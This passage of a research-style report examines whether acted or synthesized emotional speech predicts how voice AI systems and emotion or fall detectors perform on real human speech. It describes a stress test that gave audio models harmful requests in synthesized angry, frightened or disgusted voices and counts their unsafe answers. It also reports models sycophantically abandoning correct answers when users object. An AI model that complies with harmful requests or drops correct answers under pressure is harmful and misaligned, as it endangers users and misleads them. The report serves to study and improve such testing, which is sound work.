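Juslin and colleagues left out sounds without words, which may be harder to produce on request. *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (Anikin and Lima, 2018) compared 362 acted sounds from seven collections with 427 authentic ones. Anikin and Lima then asked 154 listeners to judge whether sounds were acted or authentic, using 278 of the sounds, half of them acted. The listeners were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

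Accuracy was above chance for all eight emotions and highest for achievement, anger, fear and pleasure, which also had the largest acoustic differences. The differences were relatively small for amusement, disgust and sadness. In Kamiloğlu and Sauter's *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, 201 listeners recognized some positive emotions better from spontaneous sounds and others better from posed ones. A tester therefore could not correct for acting by making the same adjustment to every emotion.

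As with the laughs and cries in the previous section, the intensity confound runs in the opposite direction from the one in speech. Higher and more variable pitch predicted authenticity, and *Human nonverbal vocalizations* (Anikin, 2020) reports that listeners tended to treat highly intense sounds as authentic. The analysis controlled for recording quality, but Anikin accepts that some of the supposedly spontaneous sounds may have involved considerable deliberate control. He also cites Engelberg and Gouzoules (2019), whose listeners could not distinguish volitional screams, mostly by professional actors, from relatively spontaneous ones. Both studies used a limited number of screams, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

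In *Emotional authenticity modulates affective and social trait inferences from voices*, Pinheiro, Anikin and colleagues (2021) ruled out two other sources of difference, voice and microphone, by recording the same six people in the same soundproof room. The speakers laughed and cried on request, then laughed at funny videos and cried over upsetting memories. When 137 listeners rated authenticity from 1 to 9, the spontaneous laughs scored 2.03 points higher than the deliberate ones, and the spontaneous cries scored 1.40 points higher.

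The difference could come partly from arousal, because spontaneous laughs sounded 1.55 points more aroused than acted ones, and spontaneous cries 0.53 points more. But ratings of authenticity and arousal were only moderately correlated (0.42 for laughs and 0.27 for cries). Listeners also trusted a speaker more when the sound seemed authentic, whereas arousal had no clear effect on trust. They were therefore responding to something besides arousal, but only a comparison at equal arousal would show how much of the difference it explains.

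An experiment with lottery winners found a larger difference. *Real-life and posed vocalizations to lottery wins differ fundamentally in their perceived valence* (Atias and Aviezer, 2020) compared real and posed reactions to wins of different sizes. According to *What Your Voice Reveals—or Doesn't Reveal—About Your Feelings* (Aschaiek, 2022), 200 people listened to amateur actors and to 153 real winners of prizes worth about $5,000 to $130,000. The listeners rated the acted reactions as positive whatever the prize, but rated the real ones as positive for small wins and negative for large ones.

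Testing a system on these actors might show nothing about how it handles joy that sounds like distress. But Atias and Aviezer compared reactions to prizes of the same size, and those reactions did not necessarily sound equally intense. The amateurs may never have come close to the excitement of someone who has just won $130,000.

Holz, Larrouy-Maestri and Poeppel (2021), in *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect*, offer some support for that explanation. They recorded ten women who were not professional actors performing six emotions without words at four intensities. Thirty listeners chose an emotion for each sound. They were right 49% of the time at low intensity, 54% at moderate, 58% at strong and only 43% at peak. For positive emotions at peak intensity, they could barely tell whether the feeling was positive or negative (54% correct, where chance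 is 50%).

Acted sounds can therefore become ambiguous too if they are intense enough. Triumph was an exception, because listeners recognized it better at peak intensity than at lower levels. Since triumph may be the closest of the six emotions to what people feel when they win a large prize, intensity might not explain the whole difference between the lottery winners and the actors.

These results also suggest that stronger emotions are not always easier to recognize. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* (2026) reviews evidence that accuracy generally rises with intensity, but by different amounts for different emotions. A tester who includes only mild and strong sounds could miss a drop in accuracy at extreme intensity, when the person may most need help.

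### Two readings of the evidence

Acted speech may be a different kind of signal from natural speech. Someone who makes a sound on purpose may control their voice in ways that a person overcome by feeling does not. If so, no selection of acted clips will remove the difference. This view is supported by the difference in how genuine acted and natural speech sound at equal intensity, and by the laughs and cries that the same people produced both on purpose and spontaneously. If this view is right, testers need new recordings of people who feel the emotion.

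On the other reading, acted speech is mostly a biased sample of intensities. Actors can perform mild emotions, as Juslin and colleagues point out, but researchers seldom ask them to. When acted and natural speech are matched for intensity, most acoustic measures show no clear change in the pattern of emotions. If this view is right, reweighting is enough, and the company with the advice line could record acted calls at every intensity and reweight the results as in the earlier example.

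Supporters of the biased-sample reading can add that everyday expression is partly posed. Pinheiro and colleagues give the example of someone who laughs to show agreement with a boss, and *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* (2025) notes that people can hold back, delay or weaken even an emotional outburst. An actor may be a reasonable stand-in for someone who is already putting on a voice. But in the 2020 field recordings, most expressions reflected what the speakers felt. Hiding real distress, as a caller might, is also a different task from acting distress that isn't there. That difference could produce the actors' tremor in the earlier example, and reweighting could not correct it.

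The matching could bias the evidence in either direction. Raters judged intensity by ear, so if acting makes a voice sound more intense, matching on those ratings removes part of the effect of acting and makes the different-signal reading look weaker than it is. But in the genuineness experiment, Juslin and colleagues could not match the individual emotions. If the acted clips contained more of the emotions that listeners find unconvincing, the experiment would overstate the effect of acting.

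The evidence supports reweighting as a partial correction for a test set with too much strong emotion, but reweighting can't remove whatever makes acted speech sound less genuine than real speech of the same intensity. That difference affects a safety test only if the system responds to it, which the listeners' ratings can't show. The company could find out by comparing how often its assistant fails on acted and real calls of the same type and intensity. If the failure rates match at each intensity level, reweighting is enough. Otherwise, the company needs more recordings of real callers.

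## Do results from synthesized speech hold for human voices?

Testers who can't hire actors can simulate callers with text-to-speech software. Voice systems tend to score about the same on synthesized and human recordings of the same words, but researchers have checked this with arithmetic problems and small talk, not distressed speech. The evidence for emotional speech is much weaker, partly because the software usually imitates emotion performed by actors.

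### Where a synthetic voice gets its emotion

Text-to-speech software turns written words into speech. The words don't determine how the voice should sound, so the tester has to specify the emotion separately. The tester can supply a few seconds of someone speaking angrily for the software to imitate when it speaks the new words. The tester can also give a label or instruction such as "angry", which the software can follow because people described some of its training recordings that way. In both cases the emotion comes from recordings of people.

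Those people were usually acting. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an open-source program, CosyVoice 2, to speak each written harmful request with the emotion in a reference clip. The clips came from CREMA-D, a collection in which actors say set sentences in several emotions, so the frightened voices in the test imitate actors performing fear.

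Emotional recordings that researchers call real may be acted too. For *TELEVAL*, a set of tests for voice systems that speak Chinese, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) preferred real recordings to synthesized ones where natural intonation was essential. But they took their emotional recordings from the Emotional Speech Dataset, whose speakers read the same sentences in five emotional states.

A synthesized voice can therefore differ from a spontaneous one because the actor did not sound like someone who felt the emotion, because the software copied the actor badly, or for both reasons. Better software reduces only the copying error, so a perfect copy of the German actors who re-enacted radio interviews would still have their livelier pitch.

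Current text-to-speech software also makes errors in copying human speech. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), Ayllon, Baird and colleagues had people rate 31 text-to-speech configurations on how well the delivery conveyed the intended emotion and meaning. The best averaged 3.64 out of 5. Some systems kept the speaker's voice consistent but produced only weak versions of laughs, screams and gasps.

Such weak sounds would add to the actors' own error, because acted laughs and cries already tend to be less intense than spontaneous ones. In ordinary speech, the errors might partly cancel, since actors vary their pitch too much and some software sounds flat. But a tester can't rely on that, because a voice may have the right amount of pitch variation overall and still put it on the wrong words.

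### How often synthetic speech passes as human

Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, played single clips to native speakers of American English (135 across all the experiments) and asked whether a person or a machine was speaking. They call the percentage of "human" answers the human fooling rate. For conversational speech, the text-to-speech software imitated two voices from Expresso, a set of recordings by professional voice actors.

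Listeners judged the actors to be human only 70.7% of the time. Two commercial systems, PlayHT and ElevenLabs, did about as well, at 71.5% and 69.9%. Five open-source systems were judged human between 30.5% and 50.3% of the time. In a smaller test, 15 listeners gave reasons for their answers, and complained of flat or monotonous delivery in 20.6% of cases for open-source speech, 5.1% for commercial speech and 2.2% for the actors.

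The choice of software could therefore affect a safety test. Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used CosyVoice software, which Varadhan and colleagues did not test, so it is hard to say how human their synthesized voices would sound to the listeners in that study. A good rating for sound quality wouldn't show that a voice passes for human. Listeners gave XTTS, an open-source system, a slightly higher quality score than the actors (76.6 against 74.8 out of 100), but took it for a human only 41.8% of the time.

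Even if the synthesized voices fooled listeners every time, that would show only that the software copies its reference recordings well. Listeners had to choose between a human and a machine, so a voice that sounded like an actor would still pass as human. Listeners often mistook the re-enacted radio interviews for real ones but judged the emotions in them differently, and the best commercial voices may have the same problem.

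Testers might ask an audio model to judge the emotion in synthesized speech as a quick check. Ayllon and colleagues compared such judgments with people's ratings of synthesized speech. The average correlation for expressive speech was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 when they excluded tests in which the words or an explicit instruction revealed the emotion. So a model that judges a synthetic caller to be frightened may be relying mostly on the caller's words.

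A system can also respond differently to a synthesized voice for reasons unrelated to emotion. Ayllon and colleagues tested transcription systems on VoxPopuli, a public collection of European Parliament speeches whose reference transcripts contain some mistakes. Some systems reproduced these mistakes when transcribing the original recordings, but largely stopped doing so when a generic synthetic voice read the correct words. The systems had probably memorized parts of the collection. In this case, the synthesized speech better predicts how they would transcribe a new speaker than the human recordings do.

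### From written tests to spoken ones

Text-to-speech lets developers reuse safety tests that they wrote for chat models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early example, in which the company's Voice Engine software read existing test prompts aloud and a classifier graded transcripts of GPT-4o's spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with written prompts and 93% with spoken ones. It avoided needless refusals 81% of the time with written prompts and 82% with spoken ones.

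These figures are evidence that the refusals the model had learned from text carried over to speech. They don't show how it would respond to a human voice, because neither version of the test used one. OpenAI warned that synthesized prompts might not represent what users would say to the model. It mentioned background noise, people talking over each other, and differences in intonation and emotional tone.

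The company examined some of this variation by repeating some tests with synthesized voices based on 27 English speakers from a wide range of countries, and found no difference in safety behavior. It also recruited more than 100 outside red-teamers. In the last phase, 65 of them talked to the model in their own voices through a phone app, though their requests were still staged.

Other models' answers changed more when researchers converted a written test to speech. Feng and colleagues gave ten audio models 520 harmful requests as text and as speech synthesized in six emotions. Averaged over the emotions, six models gave a higher share of unsafe answers to speech than to text, and four gave a lower share. The share rose from 48.5% to 73.6% for SALMONN 13B and fell from 2.9% to 0.7% for DeSTA2.5-Audio. Earlier studies found that accents and other features of a voice can affect whether a model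 refuses.

### Harmful requests in six emotions

Feng and colleagues mainly tested whether a speaker's emotion affects how often a model gives a harmful answer. They synthesized each of the 520 requests once in a neutral voice and at low, medium and high intensities of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, which made 8,320 clips. The unsafe rate is the percentage of answers that a language model judged to both follow the request and contain harmful information.

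The emotion with the highest unsafe rate varied by model. MiniCPM-o-2.6 had an unsafe rate of 3.3% for neutral voices and 8.0% for angry ones, while SALMONN 7B had 34.2% for neutral voices and 22.3% for angry ones. Two of the ten models did worst with the neutral voice, so a test that used only angry and frightened callers would have missed their worst results.

For each model, the researchers took the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate and compared that rate across three intensities. The rate was highest at medium intensity for five of the ten models, at low intensity for two, and at high intensity for two. The remaining model had the same rate at all three. Feng and colleagues suggest that audio models may be more vulnerable to subtle, naturalistic variation than to exaggerated emotion.

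That goes further than the results justify. If every intensity were equally likely to be worst, there would be about a 14% chance of medium being worst for at least five of the nine models with a clear result. Some of the differences are also tiny. DeSTA2.5-Audio gave seven unsafe answers to the 520 requests at medium intensity and six at low. And an imitation of an actor performing moderate fear isn't necessarily more natural than one of the same actor performing strong fear.

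The way the researchers selected clips may have made them even less natural. At least three annotators labeled each clip, and the researchers synthesized it again unless everyone agreed on the emotion and, for emotional clips, the intensity. To qualify, annotators had to match the labels of at least 95% of a sample of CREMA-D clips. The actors therefore influenced the test twice, as models for the synthesized voices and as the standard by which the annotators judged them.

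Requiring unanimity is reasonable in an experiment on the effect of emotion, because ambiguous clips would blur the comparison. But natural speech is often ambiguous, as Juslin and colleagues found with mild and mixed emotions. The requirement would have kept most ambiguous-sounding callers out of the test.

### Reweighting the three intensities

The emotional clips are split equally among mild, medium and strong emotion, although mild emotion is much more common than strong emotion in most natural recordings. Nobody has measured how people sound when they make harmful requests of a voice assistant, so suppose that 80% of emotional requests in use are mild, 15% are medium and 5% are strong. The table gives three models' unsafe rates, each for the model's worst emotion, with averages for equal shares and for the assumed shares, based on the formula for the failure rate in use.

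| Model and emotion | Low | Medium | High | Equal shares | 80/15/5 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, anger | 3.5% | 3.7% | 16.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| SALMONN 13B, disgust | 88.1% | 72.3% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgust | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

MiniCPM-o's rate falls by almost half because strong anger accounts for 88 of its 125 unsafe answers. SALMONN's rate rises because it did worst with mild disgust. So a test with too much strong emotion can make a system look either more or less dangerous than it is, and testers can't correct for this by lowering every result by a fixed percentage.

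The estimates also depend on how much of the speech in use is neutral. Suppose that 80% of requests are neutral and the remaining 20% divide by intensity as before. MiniCPM-o's estimate is then 3.4% and SALMONN's is 75.4%. SALMONN's estimate is lower than the original 81.0% instead of higher because its unsafe rate was 72.9% for neutral requests and 88.1% for mildly disgusted ones. A tester who counted neutral speech as mild emotion would therefore adjust SALMONN's result in the wrong direction.

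All these estimates assume that the models fail as often with a mildly angry person as with synthesized speech that imitates an actor's mild anger. Feng and colleagues did not test that, so readers can use their figures to correct for wrong shares but not for wrong failure rates. The averages in the table are also for each model's worst emotion, so they are higher than the rates for a normal mixture of emotions. None of the ten models is current in late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than how differently the models responded to the same change in shares.

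### The same words in a human voice

The most direct way to check a synthesized test is to replace the synthetic voice with a human one and keep the words the same. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model answers a question, the user objects, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. The test includes 1,319 synthesized arithmetic problems, and three people recorded 100 of them.

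Qwen2-Audio abandoned 70.2% of its correct answers with the synthetic voice and an average of 70.0% with the human voices, ranging from 66.5% to 73.1% across the three speakers. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio, the other model in this check, abandoned 2.1% with the synthetic voice and 1.0% with the human ones. That difference is trivial, because 2.1% was only two of its 95 correct answers.

The results for valid objections were slightly further apart. After a valid objection, Qwen2-Audio corrected 23.5% of its wrong answers when the voice was synthetic and 25.5% to 36.2% when the speaker was one of the three people. The difference could be chance, since there were only about 50 wrong answers per speaker, but this is the only measure on which the synthetic voice fell outside the human range for this model.

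The people recorded arithmetic problems that the researchers had chosen, so the comparison is between synthesized and scripted human speech. It also favors the synthetic voice, because someone asking about rowing speeds has little reason to sound upset. The result supports using synthesized voices for calm factual questions, but it doesn't show that a synthesized plea for help would get the same response as a real one.

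Another experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that the speed of speech can affect how often models abandon correct answers. They slowed down and sped up synthesized prompts across 48 combinations of model, dataset and type of pressure. Models abandoned correct answers less often with slow speech in 83% of the combinations, and more often with fast speech in 81%. The average change was 4.8 percentage points for slow speech and 1.7 for fast speech. In the matched recordings described earlier, mildly angry people spoke faster than actors, so a synthetic voice that copies an actor's pace might produce slightly fewer of these errors than a mildly angry person would.

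Li and colleagues also kept the words constant, but took them from natural speech. They chose 400 remarks from casual Chinese conversations, with the hesitations and mispronunciations left in, and tested five models on human and synthesized versions. A language model graded how natural and coherent the replies were. Three models scored lower with synthesized speech and two scored higher, with differences of 0.8 to 2.1 points out of 100. The top three models stayed in the same order, while the bottom two, which were only 0.02 points apart on the human recordings, swapped places.

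This is better evidence than the arithmetic problems because the words come from conversations between people. But Li and colleagues don't make clear whether the human versions are the original recordings or new readings of the same words, and a reading would not be spontaneous speech. They also warn that the result may not hold for emotional intonation, or for their tests that add a recorded cough or laugh before or after synthesized speech.

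### Similar scores from systems that ignore the voice

Human and synthetic voices would also get similar scores if a system relied only on the words. A program that transcribed the speech and discarded the recording would give the same answer to both, as long as it transcribed them correctly. Its developer might conclude that the synthetic voices were realistic, even though the system had never used the information that distinguished them from human ones.

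The systems that Li and colleagues tested seem to rely heavily on words. All 12 gave more empathetic replies when the words hinted at the speaker's emotion than when only the voice revealed it. GPT-4o's audio version scored 43.5 out of 100 with the verbal hints and 18.9 without them. A more serious example is the four voice systems that ended the call with a crying 911 caller who denied that anything was wrong.

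If this explains the similar scores, they may not stay similar. Improving a system's ability to use tone of voice also makes it more sensitive to errors in a synthetic tone. For the company with the advice line, synthesized callers could be an adequate substitute for people until an update teaches the assistant to recognize distress. A synthesized test of an emergency or medical assistant would therefore need a new check against human voices whenever the developer changes how the assistant handles audio.

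### Different words as well as different voices

Scores can change much more when testers replace the whole synthesized test with natural recordings. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) tested how well five audio models transcribe speech that mixes English with another language. For the main test, software translated about 30% of each English dialogue turn and converted the mixed text to speech. The comparison test used 20 human recordings from collections of bilingual speech, covering three language pairs. The table shows how closely the models' transcripts matched the correct ones for the two languages that appear in both tests.

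| Model | Mandarin and English, synthesized | Mandarin and English, human | Hindi and English, synthesized | Hindi and English, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 57.5% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| Gemini | 81.8% | 44.6% | 78.2% | 48.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 78.0% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 61.0% | 44.7% | 60.3% | 24.3% |
| DeSTA2 | 43.2% | 26.8% | 20.5% | 1.7% |

Every score was 14 to 40 percentage points lower on the human recordings. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings mostly stayed the same. DeSTA2 was last each time, and Gemini stayed first in Hindi, but Audio Flamingo 3 moved from third to first in Mandarin. With so few clips, it's hard to know whether that change is real. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's score of 57.5% runs from 35% to 75%.

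The synthetic voice is probably not the main reason for the drop, because the words changed too. People often put a few English words into longer stretches of another language, whereas the software had put translated phrases into English sentences. The models tended to stay in the dominant language and lose the English words. At least some of the human recordings were spontaneous, including a set of Saudi Arabic conversations on which GPT-4o scored 25.6%, but there is no synthesized Arabic test to compare them with.

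Two other parts of *SCENEBench* use artificial mixtures of sound rather than synthesized speech. Models found the artificial clips harder than natural recordings in one part and easier in the other. They identified a background noise from four options with an average accuracy of 39.6% when the researchers had laid the noise over speech and 72.0% on natural recordings, where noises often fall in the gaps between words and are easier to notice. When asked whether a sound was moving closer or further away, the models averaged 36.2% on clips with artificial changes in volume and 15.0% on natural ones, where the changes were subtler.

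Together, the comparisons suggest that, for calm speech, inventing what people say reduces a test's accuracy more than synthesizing the voice does. The evidence is indirect because the studies used different tasks and models. A direct test would give the same system natural recordings, synthesized versions of the same words, and synthesized versions of words a tester wrote.

### Scripted and naturalistic emotion

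Ayllon and colleagues offer some evidence on emotional speech from an experiment with 15 voice systems. Each system responded to a spoken scenario and, separately, to its transcript, and people rated the responses. A higher rating for the response to the spoken version would suggest that the system had made good use of the speaker's tone.

On ten scripted scenarios, ten of the 15 systems got higher ratings with the recording than with the transcript. On nine scenarios that the researchers call naturalistic, only four did, while ten got lower ratings and one got the same. For nine systems, the effect of the recording changed direction between the two sets. A developer who used only the scripted set could therefore conclude that hearing a caller's tone of voice improves a system's responses, when the system would respond better to less scripted callers if it had only the transcript.

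These results are tentative. If the differences were random, about half of the systems would change direction, so nine out of 15 is close to chance. The two sets also contained different scenarios, and "naturalistic" recordings are not necessarily of people speaking for their own purposes. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 0.17 points higher with the recording on both sets, so scripted speech was not always misleading.

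## Do detectors that pass on staged recordings pass on natural ones?

Detectors usually make more mistakes on realistic recordings than on acted ones. But the gap is a poor measure of the effect of acting, because the recordings tend to differ in other ways too, such as the number of speakers and the labeling method. A detector is a program that sorts signals into classes, such as "angry" and "neutral", or "fall" and "no fall". Each answer is right or wrong, so a detector's scores on two sets of recordings are easier to compare than a voice assistant's replies.

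### An actor, nineteen readers and a broken machine

Batliner, Fischer and colleagues wanted call-center software to detect when a customer was getting angry and pass the call to a human, which is much the same decision the assistant on the advice line has to make. Their paper *Desperately Seeking Emotions* compares three kinds of recorded anger, and *How to find trouble in communication* (2003) gives a fuller account.

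One experienced actor imagined that a computer system was malfunctioning and got angry with it. Nineteen less experienced people each read out 50 neutral and 50 angry sentences. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, another 24 people tried to schedule appointments with what they believed was a computer, while a hidden researcher controlled its answers.

The third group's anger was real but deliberately provoked. The machine followed a fixed pattern of misunderstandings. For example, it would say that an appointment at four in the morning was impossible when nobody had suggested one. One user at first explained that he was free from eight until two. When the machine gave the same answer later, he called it a "snore-bag".

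A classifier then judged each word from its pitch, energy, timing and pauses:

| Recordings | Speakers | Neutral words recognized | Angry or marked words recognized | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 1 | 95.6% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| People reading aloud | 19 | 82.0% | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| People using the "machine" | 24 | 75.4% | 70.6% | 73.0% |

Batliner and colleagues report that the classifier got 95.4%, 77.4% and 73.2% of all words right. The averages in the table are a fairer comparison because almost 94% of the actor's words were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored nearly as well on them as the classifier did.

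The researchers conclude that the voice is a less reliable sign of emotion in more realistic situations. But the average fell about 17 points between the actor and the readers, though both were acting, and only 4 more between the readers and the people with a real reason to be annoyed. Much of the first drop probably comes from having 19 voices instead of one. The actor expressed anger mainly by lengthening an important word, while the readers mostly spoke with more energy.

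Even the last 4 points may not be an effect of acting, because the labels did not mean the same thing for every group. For the actor and the readers, a word counted as angry if it came from an angry sentence. For the people using the machine, annotators marked individual words that sounded unusual, such as those spoken with strong emphasis or exaggerated clarity. In that group the classifier was detecting unusual delivery, so a furious person who spoke normally would have counted as unmarked. The first paper's subtitle mentions "actors, wizards, and human beings", but the researchers did not test the classifier on real customers.

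Huber, Batliner and colleagues (2000), in *Recognition of emotion in a realistic dialogue scenario*, show how much accuracy depends on the speaker. They cite 86% accuracy on acted anger from speakers who were not in the training data. On whole utterances from 39 Wizard-of-Oz conversations, their classifier was right 72% of the time for speakers in the training data and 66% for five who were not. They then tested every speaker in turn as a new one, using a simpler set of measurements. Average accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from 46% to 66% across eight groups of speakers.

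People who want an appointment can also show annoyance without changing their tone of voice, by swearing or by rephrasing or repeating a request. Annotators found 322 repetitions in the 24 conversations, none in the opening phase, when the machine was still cooperative. Batliner and colleagues therefore suggest looking for any sign of trouble in the conversation. They also cite a study of airline passengers reporting lost luggage, in which neither the passengers nor the staff described a single, pure emotion. An actor given a fixed sentence has to put all the anger into the voice, which gives a voice-based detector a stronger cue than many callers would.

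### Training on one collection and testing on another

The percentages from 2000 and 2003 no longer show what software can do, because large networks pretrained on speech have replaced those classifiers. The newer networks still do much worse on recordings unlike those they were trained on. In *Parameter Efficient Finetuning for Speech Emotion Recognition and Domain Adaptation*, Lashkarashvili, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two of them to choose between happy, sad, angry and neutral, using read sentences from the English part of the Emotional Speech Dataset and improvised dialogue from IEMOCAP. The table gives the accuracy of the larger network, HuBERT.

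| Training data | Tested on read sentences | Tested on improvised dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences | 96.1% | 50.7% |
| Improvised dialogue | 35.4% | 68.7% |

The network trained on read sentences was 45 percentage points less accurate on improvised dialogue than on read sentences. A network trained on improvised dialogue still got only 68.7% of it right, so about 27 of the 45 points reflect how hard the improvised test is, and the other 18 reflect the change of training data. The accuracy of the smaller network, wav2vec 2.0, fell further, from 91.6% to 33.0%.

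Accuracy also fell sharply in the other direction. The network trained on improvised dialogue classified only 35.4% of read sentences correctly, even though read sentences are the easier test for a network trained on them. It had learned one collection, with its own speakers, microphones and way of expressing emotion, so more lifelike training data did not make the detector work everywhere.

The read sentences were still useful for training. When Lashkarashvili and colleagues trained HuBERT on them before training it on improvised dialogue, its accuracy on improvised dialogue reached as much as 74.7%, up from 68.7% without the first step. Acted speech may therefore help in building a detector even when it can't be used to estimate reliably how well the detector will work.

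Actors performed both the scripted and the improvised dialogues in IEMOCAP, but *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a move from the scripted dialogues to the improvised ones as a move from "acted" to "natural" emotion. Readers who rely on such labels could mistake a change in acting style for a test on real speech.

*The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion* (Dhamyal, Memon and colleagues, 2019) compares staged recordings from IEMOCAP with natural speech from podcasts and television programs. Networks of the same design, trained separately on each collection, scored 72% on IEMOCAP and 52.4% on the natural speech. But about half of the natural training clips were labeled happy, so if the test clips had the same mix, always answering "happy" would have scored about 50%. Always answering "neutral", the most common label in IEMOCAP, would have scored 31%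 there. The network may therefore have learned even less from the natural speech than the two scores suggest, or the annotators' labels may have been too inconsistent to learn from.

### The newest tests on spontaneous speech

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used spontaneous rather than acted speech, and reports that the 93 teams improved significantly on strong baseline systems. The recordings came from MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast clips. According to *MATER* (2025), which describes one of the entries, the training set had 84,260 clips from 2,112 speakers, whereas IEMOCAP has ten speakers.

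One team's system for naming the emotion in a clip had a macro F1 score of 39.8% on the official test. Macro F1 combines the share of each emotion's clips that the system finds with the share of its guesses of that emotion that are right, then averages the results over all the emotions. Guessing among the eight emotions would score about 12.5%, so the system had clearly learned something, but a product that relied on it would often name the wrong emotion.

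The gap between HuBERT's 96.1% and the challenge's 39.8% can't be attributed to acting alone. The challenge used eight emotions, including contempt and disgust, while HuBERT had to choose among four, and the two scores measure different things. Podcasters also know they are talking to an audience, so even these recordings may differ from a private phone call.

The test set isn't a sample of everyday podcast speech either, because its 3,200 clips are balanced across the eight emotions, which are unevenly represented in the training data. In terms of the formula for the failure rate in use, the recordings are natural, but the organizers set the share of each emotion. Balancing the emotions prevents a system from scoring well by ignoring rare ones, but a developer would have to reweight the results to estimate how often the system makes mistakes in use.

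Annotators could not agree on the emotion in some natural clips. *MATER* leaves these clips out, while *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025) includes them in the training data for a rival system. A detector on a phone line can't skip such calls, and its score on clear cases doesn't show how it will handle them.

### When improvised speech is easier

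IEMOCAP provides some evidence that less scripted speech is not always harder to classify. In *Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition in Speech* (Mangalam and Guha, 2017), a classifier trained on both the improvised and scripted halves of the collection recognized the emotion in 73.0% of improvised utterances and 56.8% of scripted ones. Mangalam and Guha conclude that emotion is easier to detect in spontaneous speech.

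Both the scripted and the improvised speech were acted, so the result can't support a conclusion about natural speech. The classifier may have done better on improvised speech because actors express emotion more clearly in their own words. The difference may also come from the mix of emotions, since the classifier recognized 76.9% of sad utterances but only 37.0% of joyful ones. If the scripted half contained more joy, it would be harder to classify regardless of how the actors spoke.

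The size of the difference also depends on the model. With a random forest classifier instead, it shrank from about 16 percentage points to 4 (66.0% and 62.1%). Lashkarashvili and colleagues trained and tested models on the same half of IEMOCAP, either scripted or improvised. HuBERT did slightly better on scripted speech (71.6% scripted, 68.7% improvised), while wav2vec 2.0 did worse on it (58.0% and 67.6%). The researchers tested on only one of the five recording sessions, so HuBERT's small advantage on scripted speech could be chance.

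The effect may also be specific to this collection. In the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, adding scripted speech to improvised speech did not make a model perform worse. Its developers think its scripted recordings express emotion more consistently than IEMOCAP's. The labels "scripted" and "improvised" therefore don't reliably indicate how difficult a test will be, because a good script may produce clearer emotion than a bad improvisation.

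### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of acting on a detector, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. Albanie, Nagrani and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Recognition in Speech using Cross-Modal Transfer in the Wild*, describe several other ways that acted recordings usually differ from natural ones. Actors tend to record in studios, without background chatter, echoes or overlapping voices. Acted collections also have few speakers, so a detector can learn the habits of particular people.

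Labels are harder to match. An acted clip is labeled with the emotion the actor was told to perform. For a natural clip, usually nobody knows what the speaker felt, so researchers rely on annotators' judgments. Suppose a detector distinguishes angry from neutral speech correctly 95% of the time in both settings. The acted labels are all correct, but annotators mislabel 20% of the natural clips, independently of the detector's mistakes. The detector's score on natural clips is then 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%, or 77%, where the second term counts the clips that both the detector and the annotators get wrong. That is 18 points below its score on acted clips, even though it is equally accurate on both.

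The number and mix of classes matter too, as the podcast results illustrate, and so does emotion intensity.

The re-enacted German radio interviews come close to a fair comparison, because the original and acted versions share the same words, emotion labels and some background noise. We would learn much more about the effect of acting by comparing a detector's scores on these two versions than by comparing its scores on a studio collection and a podcast collection.

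### People who fall on purpose

In some fields, safety tests use staged inputs. Older people wear fall detectors, which measure acceleration with a sensor, so that help can come quickly if they fall. Developers often test these detectors on acted falls, in which volunteers throw themselves onto a mattress.

In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) ran 13 published detection methods on sensor data from 29 real falls by older adults. The methods detected a considerably smaller share of these falls than of simulated ones. They raised an alarm when the measurements crossed fixed thresholds, so they could miss a fall that produced a different pattern of movement.

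The likely cause is that people who fall by accident try to stay upright. They grab at furniture, take an extra step or twist to protect themselves, while a volunteer falls on purpose and knows the landing will be soft. Including more forward falls or fewer sideways ones would not correct this, because the volunteers don't try to stay upright in any of them.

The results for any one method are uncertain because there were only 29 falls. Real falls are hard to record because nobody knows when they will happen. Bagalà and colleagues call for a large shared database of real falls for designing and testing better detectors.

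Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Accuracy of SVM-Based Fall Detection System*, report that a later system detected more falls than existing ones and raised far fewer false alarms. It raised no false alarms in about 28.5 hours of recordings from young adults, but among older adults the rate ranged from 0 to 0.3 an hour, depending on the person. At the highest rate, someone who wore the device all day and night would set off about seven false alarms a day. A test on young adults alone would therefore have missed this problem, even if all their movements had been natural.

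### Microphones that listen for aggression

Testing on natural sounds can also reveal false alarms that a test of acted emergencies would miss. In 2019 ProPublica tested a Louroe Electronics microphone with software that its Dutch maker, Sound Intelligence, says can detect aggression in a voice. Hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, stores and prisons used the software, according to a ProPublica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

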